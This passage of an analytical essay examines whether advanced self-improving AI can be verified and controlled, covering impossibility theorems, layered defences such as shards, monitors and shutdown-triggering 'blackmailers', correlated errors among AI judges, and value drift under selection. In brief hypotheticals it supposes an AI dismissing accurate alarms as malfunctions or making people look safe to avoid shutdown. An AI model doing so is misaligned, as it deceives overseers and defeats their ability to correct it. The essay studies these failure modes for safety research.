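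Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, observes that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with fixed memory and finite precision. Checking such models is possible in principle, but checking a large network thoroughly can take impossibly long in the worst case. Agarwal proves that no checker can always reject misaligned systems, always pass aligned ones, and finish in reasonable time, though any two of these are possible together. A defender would normally accept that some aligned systems fail the check.

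In Agarwal's smallest example, each system answers "yes" to every number above some threshold between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a million tests elsewhere would not distinguish them, but one test at 0.05 would. Tests of a large network normally risk missing the inputs that matter, because nobody knows which ones make it behave badly.

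The impossibility side's best answer to CSER is that nobody writes a modern AI line by line. Developers set up a training process that produces it, so the result resembles Landry's alien message more than a proof by Pythagoras. A wrapper like the pressure rules still works for such an AI, because a pressure is a single number with a known safe range. The design of a new medicine has no such range, and proofs about outputs become less useful as safe outputs become harder to define.

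### Proofs for a system that keeps learning

An AI that keeps learning becomes a different program with each update. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to these updates. If a self-modification process can turn some safe system into an unsafe one, then, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will stay safe after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given a lasting certificate of safety.

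That conclusion is too strong for some properties. The learned program inside the pressure rules could retrain every night for ever, and the orders would stay between 1 and 8 bar as long as no update could change the rules. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the permitted changes are restricted, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. So a learning system can stay in the provable class if what it learns is separate from what guarantees safety. Landry could answer that a self-maintaining AI also replaces the chips that run the rules. A proof about code assumes that the hardware keeps executing the code, but cannot guarantee that it will.

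Changes that no fixed wrapper covers need a gate that accepts good updates and refuses bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the general case, no gate can both refuse every update that fails to improve the system and accept every update that would improve it. Checking every proposal works if the set of proposals is known and finite and the gate only has to compare their scores on a limited test. But a series of accepted updates can raise the test score while the true score falls.

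A gate might instead be allowed to make mistakes, as long as they stay rare enough in total. Suppose it wrongly accepts a dangerous update 1% of the time. Over 100 dangerous proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%. If the error rate starts at 1% and halves with each proposal, the total chance stays below 2% however long the process lasts. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the error rates to add up to a finite sum while the gate goes on accepting useful updates without end. The paper proves that some conditions allow both and others make them incompatible. An error rate that keeps falling is hard to achieve, because the proposals come from an increasingly capable system.

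A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tries a practical version that replaces the proof with statistical evidence and limits the total risk of error over the whole series of updates. In a demonstration with an image classifier, the method accepted one update and rejected the next. This is little evidence of how it would handle a thousand updates to a system that runs factories, but the method can at least be scaled up and measured.

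### Chaos and the balanced pole

Petillo derives a different kind of limit from chaos. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon forecasts centuries of history and steers it with small, well-placed interventions. This works because people in large numbers behave like a gas, whose pressure is steady because it averages over trillions of molecules, even though nobody can follow any one of them. Petillo thinks a self-sufficient AI would need Seldon's powers in a world that behaves more like three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny difference at the start leads to entirely different paths. The AI's small interventions would be too weak, and larger ones would have side effects of their own.

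Petillo is right that intelligence buys little extra foresight in a chaotic system. If errors double every *T* days, a forecast with starting error δ stays within a tolerable error Δ for

$$t = T \log_2 (\Delta / \delta)$$

If a forecast's errors double every day and start at a millionth of the size that matters, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only about 10 days.

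Control often needs much less foresight than this. A thermostat needs no weather forecast because it works by feedback, responding to the temperature it measures. Feedback can even steady something unstable, such as a metre-long pole balanced on its end. Left alone, the pole's lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second. Suppose a machine measures the lean fifty times a second, with an error of up to half a degree, and each time moves the base to cancel the lean it measured. The leftover error grows by about 7% between corrections, to at most 0.54 degrees. If draughts add at most 0.2 degrees each time, the lean stays below 0.8 degrees indefinitely, although nobody could predict its direction a minute ahead.

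Engineers also control one body in a three-body system without forecasting its path years ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point where the pull of the Sun and the Earth makes its path unstable, and its operators keep it there by firing small thrusters every few weeks.

Feedback fails when the correction comes too late. If the machine measured the pole only every two seconds, a lean of half a degree would have time to double ten times, and the pole would fall. Feedback also fails when the sensor misses the variable that matters, when the push is too weak, or when the first large error can't be undone. The factory's solvent combines several of these problems, since the AI doesn't measure the solvent's effect on soil, and by the time farmers notice, nobody can remove it. For an AI's defences, chaos matters mainly where harm grows faster than it can be detected and repaired. The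 fact that the world as a whole is unpredictable doesn't establish that its dangerous parts behave this way.

### How much variety a controller must match

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. A controller faces a set of possible disturbances and has a set of possible responses. If no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

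$$\text{number of outcomes} \geq \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

To hold the outcome at a single value, the controller therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

Suppose a raw material reaches one of the factories with between 1 and 6 units too much acid, and the plant can add 0, 2 or 4 units of neutraliser. Six disturbances divided by three responses gives at least two outcomes, and the plant can achieve exactly two:

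| Excess acid on arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutraliser added | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Excess acid left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If patients can tolerate 2 units, three responses are enough to keep them safe. If the material also comes in ten colours and on any of seven days of the week, there are 420 kinds of delivery, but the plant still needs only three responses because colour and weekday do not affect the acid. Ashby's condition no longer holds for the full 420, since the same dose gives the same result for a red delivery on Monday and an otherwise identical blue one on Friday. The controller only has to match the variety that could push the protected outcome out of its safe range.

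The Conant-Ashby theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant in 1970, concerns regulators that make the outcome as uniform as possible. It shows that the simplest of these always give the same response when the system is in the same state. Their responses thus form a map of the system's states, possibly a very coarse one. This is a weaker result than the theorem's slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the example, the "model" is the middle row of the table, which groups six levels of acid into three pairs and includes no chemistry.

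*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this theorem in arguing that absolute control is impossible, and claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. Neither result implies this. The plant needs only three responses for 420 kinds of delivery, and a wall keeps out floods, wolves and burglars without distinguishing between them.

Landry's side can still use Ashby's law. The designers have to know that colour is irrelevant, so if the blue deliveries contained a poison, the plant would let them through. An AI that invents new processes also adds new columns to the table. But the law does not settle Landry's inequality, because it does not determine whether new responses arrive as fast as new harmful disturbances.

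### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gathers arguments from many fields and concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Yampolskiy argues that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI, and that anything less than 100% isn't enough when extinction is possible.

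Yampolskiy also argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that AI safety researchers skipped this step. He knows of no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved in principle. The complaint is fair, because the field often treats success as a matter of time and money.

The best reply to the claim that safe AI is impossible comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who is not an optimist, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length. The claim covers every mind that could ever be designed, so a single counterexample would refute it. People once made the same kind of claim about heavier-than-air flight. A lack of proof that control is possible is therefore no evidence that it is impossible, and the claim that it is impossible needs at least as much support as the claim that it is possible.

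The burden of proof depends on what someone is proposing. A company that wants to switch on an AI that could kill everyone should have to show that it is safe enough, and Yampolskiy is right that the company can't rely on hope. Someone who wants the world to give up such AI permanently, on the ground that no design could ever work, should have to give a comparably strong argument.

### What remains to be measured

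Gumbau Mezquita, whose theorems are among the most sweeping, writes that whether a particular system ever falls into the gap they leave is an empirical question. An observer in the factories could begin to answer it by recording, for each generation of the AI, how many new kinds of harmful event appeared, how many the safeguards already had a response for, and how long the others went unnoticed compared with how fast they spread. The records would also show how much useful work the AI could still do within proven limits. If, generation after generation, the events without a response became more numerous or spread faster than people and machines could find them, Landry's claim would gain support that the theorems do not provide.

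## Many layers of defence, and whether they fail together

Dakara accepts that parts of a superintelligence will sometimes go wrong, and looks for ways to arrange them so that they never all go wrong at once. If that worked, the AI would only have to catch each fault while enough healthy parts remained to repair it, rather than foresee every threat to its goals. Dakara sketched several arrangements of this kind in the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* and expected a superintelligence to think of far better ones.

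### Dakara's designs

In the simplest design, a hundred layers of defence guard the AI against unwanted changes. When selection corrupts one layer, the other 99 alert the AI, which replaces the corrupted layer. Selection would have to defeat all hundred at once, and Dakara doubts that evolution often does this. If a hundred layers were too few, the AI could add more, and Dakara raised the number to 100,000 over the exchange.

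Medicine gives this idea some support. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium that resists one still dies from the others. Taking the drugs one after another can breed bacteria that resist them all. But some bacteria have pumps that expel many different drugs, so a single change can weaken several treatments together.

The layers would stop a fault confined to one layer, such as a worn-out sensor or a bad update, as long as another layer recognised it, but not a fault shared by every layer or one in the AI that replaces faulty layers. An AI whose aims had drifted might treat an accurate alarm as a malfunction and replace the layer that raised it. If it built every replacement from the same flawed blueprint, the replacements would have the flaw too.

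Another design splits the AI into a hundred parts, which Dakara calls shards. Each has its own layers of security, and the AI acts only if all hundred agree. Only one shard receives each new piece of information, and that shard then proposes what to do. If it proposes turning the universe into paperclips, the other 99 conclude that something has compromised it, delete it and install a new one.

This would stop a sudden change in one shard that leads to an obviously terrible plan, but it does much less against a plan that looks reasonable. Suppose one shard of the factory AI learns some new chemistry and proposes the solvent that later damages the soil. The other 99 don't know the chemistry, so they can't check the proposal. Approving all such proposals on trust would protect nobody, and rejecting them all would prevent the AI from ever using what it learns. The first shard could teach the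 others the chemistry, but whatever misled it might then mislead them too. All hundred shards also begin as parts of one AI, so they share any mistake in its original values.

Requiring unanimity also blocks many good plans, 63% of them if each shard independently objects to 1%. The rule protects people from harmful actions, but it can also cause harmful delays, such as when one faulty shard holds up the delivery of an antidote.

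Dakara's most detailed design combines protectors, monitors and blackmailers. Protectors would keep the AI's values fixed no matter what it experiences. Several independent protectors would run at once, so that one could fail without harm. They resemble the error-correcting codes that preserve stored data, and they would also preserve any mistake in the original values.

*Monitors* watch the protectors and one another, and vote on a repair when they detect a malfunction. A malfunction would do damage only if about half of the monitors were faulty too. If errors are independent and each of five monitors is wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. With 101 monitors, the figure falls to about 1 in 10²⁴. But a vote also overrules a lone monitor that has noticed something the others missed, and a faulty majority could "repair" the healthy ones. Monitors may also be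 unable to judge systems more capable than themselves.

*Blackmailers* watch humanity, and they shut down or reset the AI if something bad happens to people. The AI knows this, so it has a reason to keep people safe. Blackmailers would stop visible harm that builds up gradually, even if every monitor had missed its cause. But they can't prevent the first harm, and they would respond to the solvent only after twenty years. Since they respond to harm from any source, they might also switch off the factories during a natural epidemic, when patients most need the medicines. An AI could also avoid a shutdown by making people look safe when they aren't.

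### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of a hundred layers fails on 10% of the occasions when the AI needs it. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the odds for any other, the chance that all hundred fail on the same occasion is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No real machine is that reliable, and the number is so small only because the calculation leaves out everything the layers have in common.

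Now suppose that 1% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables every layer at once. That cause strikes on 10% × 1% of occasions, or 1 in 1,000. For *n* layers, the chance that all of them fail is then roughly

$$P \approx 0.001 + 0.099^{\,n}$$

Extra layers shrink the second term but do nothing to the first.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | The same, with 1% of failures shared |
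|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

After the fifth layer, another 95 make almost no difference to the risk, because a single fault or blind spot can disable several safeguards together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Finding and removing nine-tenths of the shared causes would cut the risk tenfold.

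The difference matters even under Dakara's comparative standard, which only requires the layers to last longer than humanity would without the AI. If the AI needed its layers once a month, and each time there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would all fail, total failure would take about 83 years on average, whether there were a hundred layers or a hundred thousand. People could reasonably expect to last longer than that on their own.

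Aircraft engines show both how well redundancy works and how it fails. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly on fewer. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta, and all four stopped. The engines could back each other up if one broke a fan blade, but the ash affected them all, so a fifth engine would not have helped. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft descended below the cloud, and landed safely.

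Dakara relies on replacing failed layers quickly, which works only while at least one layer still functions well enough to report the fault. When a shared cause disables every layer, something outside them has to detect the failure.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of how often separately built safeguards share a fault comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

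In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

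Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students' programs failed together because the students had misunderstood the same things. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. The shared faults that the researchers examined all turned up at both universities, even though the two groups were kept apart. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer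 also contained several of these shared faults.

Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen trio would have failed together in about 37 of every million cases. The average single program failed in about 700, so a vote among three would have cut failures to roughly a twentieth. If the programs had failed independently, the trio's failure rate would have been about one in a million, more than thirty times lower.

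Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they wrote that the result did not mean N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Designers have no practical way to measure how independent a set of layers is when the required failure rate is extremely low, which is when independence matters most. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such rates. At one failure per billion hours, a tester would expect to wait about 114,000 years to see a failure. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the tests would cover only cases that somebody had thought to include.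 Testing therefore couldn't confirm a figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would always rest on an argument about why the layers have nothing in common.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The layers of defence around a powerful AI would probably be AI systems themselves. Cost used to discourage engineers from building many versions of the same program, but language models have made extra versions cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this method again. But models that learned from much the same text may share more misconceptions than students who took similar courses.

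Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel of models really has. Nine models from seven companies judged pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of a hundred people and calculated how strongly the models' errors went together. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

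$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes. A hundred equally correlated judges would count as 2.5, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped, because models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones. The pair with the most similar errors was an Anthropic model and a Google model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as panels of models. However, the test sentences were often ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people about one hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

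The same pattern appears where the right answers are less open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

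The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% matters for Dakara's monitors because it shows that the members of a panel that catch an error can be outvoted. If any one monitor could halt an action, the panel would catch more errors, but it would also halt a great many harmless actions, as the hundred shards did. Designers can choose how to balance missed errors against false alarms, but they can't remove the trade-off by adding more copies of similar models.

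Comparing models with one another can also miss some of the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers, by looking for contradictions that several models have in common. The method misses a mistaken belief that the models share and apply consistently, because it produces no contradictions. Even a large group of monitors with the same mistaken belief could therefore check one another for years without finding it.

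### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable ones were more alike. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

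Two models that each get 80% of five-option questions right would give the same answer 65% of the time if their errors were unrelated: 64% when both are right and 1% when both pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree 79% of the time, the score is (0.79 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means they always agree.

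The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were clearly more alike on both sets of questions. Harder questions made models only slightly more alike, so difficulty explained little of the trend. Early evidence also suggested that switching to a different architecture might not restore much diversity.

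*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models that shared a developer or a base design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they shared neither.

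Faulty test questions may explain part of this trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded mistakes. That would make good models look more alike than they are. But this probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because the similarity also appears among models that still make many real errors.

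Two models can fail together less often even as their errors become more similar. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time, and a second makes the same mistake in 40% of those cases. Both are wrong 8% of the time. If their successors are each wrong only 5% of the time but share 60% of their mistakes, they fail together 3% of the time. The pair is safer, even though the second model now catches only 40% of the first one's errors instead of 60%. On a fixed set of tasks, better layers can therefore meet the trend standard while each extra layer becomes less useful. But a more capable AI also takes on harder tasks, and nobody has measured whether joint failures become rarer on those too.

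The measurements also come from models answering questions without any attempt to mislead them. Selection and deliberate attack both favour whatever gets past every layer, so they would tend to turn up the shared mistakes that ordinary testing rarely triggers.

An AI could seek independence more deliberately than any of these panels did. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways in which several components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance for diversity. A superintelligence might be much better at this than people are. It could also combine safeguards that work on different principles. A language model's misunderstanding of chemistry wouldn't affect a valve that stays shut above a certain pressure, although the valve could still jam.

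### Layers that work and dangers they miss

Layered defences can fail because a layer doesn't work or because no layer addresses the danger. *Reliability* is how often a layer does what its designers intended, and *coverage* is the range of dangers that at least one layer addresses. In the earlier example of the program that orders too many spare parts, a hundred layers might check its code, spending and honesty without error, but the over-ordering would still spread if none of them tracked how much steel the AI's own upkeep consumes.

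If a fraction *u* of dangers falls outside every layer's coverage, the chance of missing a danger is

$$u + (1 - u) \times P$$

where *P* is the chance that all the relevant layers fail. With *u* at 2%, even a perfect set of layers misses 2% of dangers. More layers help only if they look for something new. Unlike *P*, *u* is almost impossible to estimate in advance, because doing so means counting dangers that nobody has thought of.

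Testing can miss the same dangers as the defences. Dakara suggests that the AI could have expert hackers attack copies of its defences and could run 10,000 simulations, each covering 100,000 years. If no simulation ended in a breach, the AI could be fairly confident that the chance of a breach in 100,000 years was below about 3 in 10,000. But that figure would apply to the simulated world, which contains only the dangers that the AI modelled and those that follow from them. If the AI overlooked a danger when it built its defences, it might also leave that danger out of its simulations.

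Landry used the Boeing door panel to argue that control fails where intelligence "forgot to look", but the example fits that description badly. US investigators believed that four key bolts were missing from the panel (Fortune, 2024), and Boeing's engineers knew that it needed bolts. Landry imagined a distracted worker forgetting to put them in and an inspector skipping that door. That would be a failure of reliability, because the factory has the right checks but doesn't carry them out.

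John Downer, who studies how engineers judge the safety of complex machines, makes a related distinction between avoidable errors and "rational accidents", whose causes are hidden in the uncertainties of experts' tests and models. He writes in The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that manufacturers are rarely to blame when airliners fail, and that when they are, the failure has almost always been a rational accident. He considers the door panel unusual because it looks like an avoidable error. The ash over Jakarta would have been a better example for Landry's argument, because the industry had not imagined an airliner losing all its engines.

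The critic who cited the low failure rates of complex systems in a comment on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* credited them partly to backups and to running the systems below their limits. Ellen doubted that backups would still work in an AI that keeps rewriting its software and changing its hardware. The doubt is reasonable. Aircraft manufacturers change their designs slowly, so an airline flying a new model can rely on much of what was learned from earlier ones. An AI that redesigns itself every month would keep losing some of that experience, and its layers of defence might be suited to the faults of earlier versions rather than the current one.

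Layers made from language models have the same problem. A participant in the discussion under *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* accepted that developers could make such models 99.99% reliable at a specific job in a specific situation, but noted that they sometimes behave wildly in strange situations. A layer's record of success in familiar situations shows that it is reliable there, but gives little information about whether it will work in unfamiliar ones.

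### A barrier without a pinhole

Landry's most demanding test for any defence is a barrier that must never have a hole. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* explains the argument that machines and living things have such different physical needs that a barrier must keep them apart. Only the machines would have the materials and energy to maintain it. A "single momentary pinhole" at any time could let through a new kind of machine that copies itself and uses up the matter that life depends on.

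If that is right, layers are almost irrelevant, since any defence that can fail eventually will. But the argument assumes that every failure is fatal, and an escape need not be. Suppose each escaped machine makes 0.8 copies of itself, on average, before it breaks down or something destroys it. One escape then leads to about five machines in all, and the line dies out. If each makes more than one copy on average, the population can grow, and the outcome depends on how quickly somebody responds. Starting from one machine, a population that doubles every month reaches 64 after half a year, which a team of inspectors could probably handle, while one that doubles every hour reaches about 17 million after a day.

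People already maintain a leaky barrier against something that multiplies, the screwworm fly, whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. After clearing it from North and Central America, governments kept it out by releasing sterile flies over eastern Panama, so that wild females there would mate without producing young. When screwworms turned up in the Florida Keys in 2016, officials eradicated them within months. But in 2023 the fly began breaking through in Panama, and within about two years it had spread through Central America into Mexico. Officials could contain a breach if they acted in time, but when they didn't, the fly returned to much of the area the barrier had protected.

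The Boeing accident was also repairable. The pilots landed safely. Armstrong reported for City St George's, University of London, that airlines then found loose hardware on other 737 Max aircraft, and that the US aviation regulator grounded 171 of them for inspection. The accident exposed a fault in many aircraft before anyone was killed. Luck helped, because the panel came off soon after take-off and the results would have been much worse at cruising height. Landry added that a passenger might easily have been sitting beside the panel.

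In other cases there is no time for repair. Landry mentioned Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed so much that the bomb released about two and a half times the energy they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody could correct the mistake once the explosion began, and more layers of checking by people who shared the assumption would not have revealed it beforehand.

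Defences can therefore tolerate small holes if harm spreads slowly enough for someone to find and reverse it. Landry's demand for near-perfection is fair for harms that spread faster than people can respond, or that nobody can undo. A designer who can't make a barrier perfect can still slow the spread of harm after a breach by keeping plants far apart, building machines that can't copy themselves without a rare part, or releasing new products in one region at a time.

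Landry's side is sceptical of repair by rollback, in which the AI restores an earlier version of its software when something goes wrong. The objection in the summary is that this means releasing code and only then finding out what it does. That objection is strong if the code is released everywhere at once, but weak if it is released in a single sealed plant. Rollback also restores only the AI, so the solvent would stay in the soil.

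A commenter on the summary identified another gap in the barrier argument. The argument is that machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier because people have nothing to offer them in exchange. This assumes an AI that doesn't already care about people, but Dakara's designs are for one that does. For an aligned AI, the only question is whether it could maintain the barrier well enough.

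### What the layers add to the burden

Every layer can itself break, drift or do harm. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components. They also describe how engineers once argued that each version in N-version programming could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because a vote would catch the errors. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. If people trust the number of layers, they may stop taking care over each one.

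The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of layers. If every layer can affect every other, 10,000 layers form about 50 million pairs. The AI could reduce the number of interacting pairs by isolating the layers from one another, but the layers in Dakara's design have to monitor one another to work. More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer raises one false alarm every thousand days, 100,000 layers raise a hundred a day. The AI might respond to each one by replacing a healthy layer, and each replacement could introduce a fault.

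Layers that can act are more dangerous than layers that can only report. Monitors need to be able to repair protectors, shards to delete one another, and blackmailers to shut down an AI that may be running the world's supply of medicine. A fault in any of these layers could cause the kind of disaster that layer was meant to prevent. An attacker who took over the blackmailers could also threaten to use them.

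If each layer adds even a small risk of its own, that is enough to reverse the benefit of having many. Suppose that, in the earlier example where 1% of failures have a shared cause, each layer also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe by itself on any occasion. The total risk is lowest with about five layers, at roughly 1 in 940. With a hundred layers it rises to 1 in 500, about the same as with three. With 10,000 it is nearly 10%, only slightly lower than with a single layer.

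The figures are invented, and a careful designer might make the added risk per layer much smaller. But unless that risk is zero, there is some number of layers beyond which adding another does more harm than good. An AI that wanted stronger protection would do better to make a few layers different from one another, widen what they look for, and slow down the harms that get through.

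## Whether error correction can stop values from drifting

Computers lose very little of what they store because they keep extra information about each file and use it to repair damage. Dakara's protectors would guard an AI's values similarly. This would be enough if drift were a kind of damage, but Landry and Ellen think it is closer to evolution, in which a population can change even when nearly every copy is accurate.

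### How selection could change an AI's parts

Natural selection needs variation, differences in how well the variants persist or multiply, and inheritance of those differences. The factory AI's ordering programs had all three, since they differed slightly and the AI copied the ones from its most reliable plants. Equipping every new plant from an archived master copy would have removed inheritance and stopped the process. The over-ordering would then have stayed where it began, but so would any useful trick learned at one plant.

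An AI that wants to keep the useful tricks has to let its programs vary and then weed out the bad variants. Suppose a bad variant multiplies faster than the original by a fraction *s* each time the AI copies its programs, and checks then remove a fraction *c* of the variants. In each round, the number of variants relative to originals changes by a factor of

$$(1+s)(1-c)$$

A variant spreads despite correction if this factor is above 1, which happens when *c* is less than *s*/(1 + *s*). If the variant has a 10% advantage, checks that remove just over 9.1% of its instances in each round are enough to make it decline.

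This is encouraging for the defence, because the formula suggests that checks can work even if they miss most individuals of a harmful kind, as long as they don't miss the kind altogether. If they don't recognise a variant, *c* is zero, and a variant with a 10% advantage grows from one in a million to equal numbers with the original in about 145 rounds. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Ellen wrote that correction has to be both comprehensive and fast enough if selection favours harmful errors. Ellen adds, under *The Control Problem*, that removing the misaligned parts researchers can detect leaves the undetected ones to gain influence.

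How strongly selection acts on AI also depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AIs drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. They agree that AIs reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also takes the evolutionary worry seriously, but judges unsupervised reproduction to be further off than a recent paper suggested.

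Domestication protects against traits that the breeder watches for, but much less against other traits that come along with them. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces, for example, also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The factory AI was acting as a breeder too, and the over-ordering was a side effect of its choices.

### What codes can preserve

The simplest error-correcting code stores the same binary digit three times and goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

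$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001%.

Copies also have to be repaired, since damage accumulates. Gács (1986) notes that information stored during a computation decays and "therefore must be actively maintained". Suppose each of three copies of a digit has a 1% chance of flipping in any year. Without repairs, the majority will be wrong after a century about 40% of the time. If a machine checks the copies every year and corrects any that differs from the other two, the chance of losing the digit during the century is about 3%. Monthly repairs reduce it to about 0.25%.

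The machine that takes the vote can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that this need not be fatal. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), von Neumann had guessed as much from animal brains, which reason reliably with noisy parts. Take three independent signals, each wrong with probability *p*, and feed them into a majority gate that reverses its own answer with probability ε. The output is wrong with probability

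$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

If gates fail 1% of the time, the signal's error rate settles at about 1.03%, no matter how many rounds of voting it passes through. If they fail 20% of the time, a signal that starts out correct is wrong 20% of the time after one round, 26% after two and 30% after three, and its error rate approaches 50% with further rounds. Errors stay bounded indefinitely if the gates' failure rate is below one in six, but the signal is eventually lost at higher rates.

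That threshold is for passing a signal along, and the threshold for computing with it depends on the circuit's design. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the threshold is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for formulas (circuits in which each gate has a single output wire) built from two-input gates. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) says that von Neumann's scheme protects against noise with a modest number of extra gates.

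Living things face a similar threshold. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen considered a gene sequence of *L* letters that reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, with a chance *u* of miscopying each letter. The original sequence persists only if

$$\sigma (1-u)^L > 1, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

With σ = 2 and one error per 10,000 letters, the limit is about 6,900 letters. Many viruses that copy their RNA without proofreading have about this error rate and genomes of around 10,000 letters. Coronaviruses, which do proofread, have genomes about three times as long. Better correction has gone together with more complicated organisms, and Dakara's side would hope for the same in AI.

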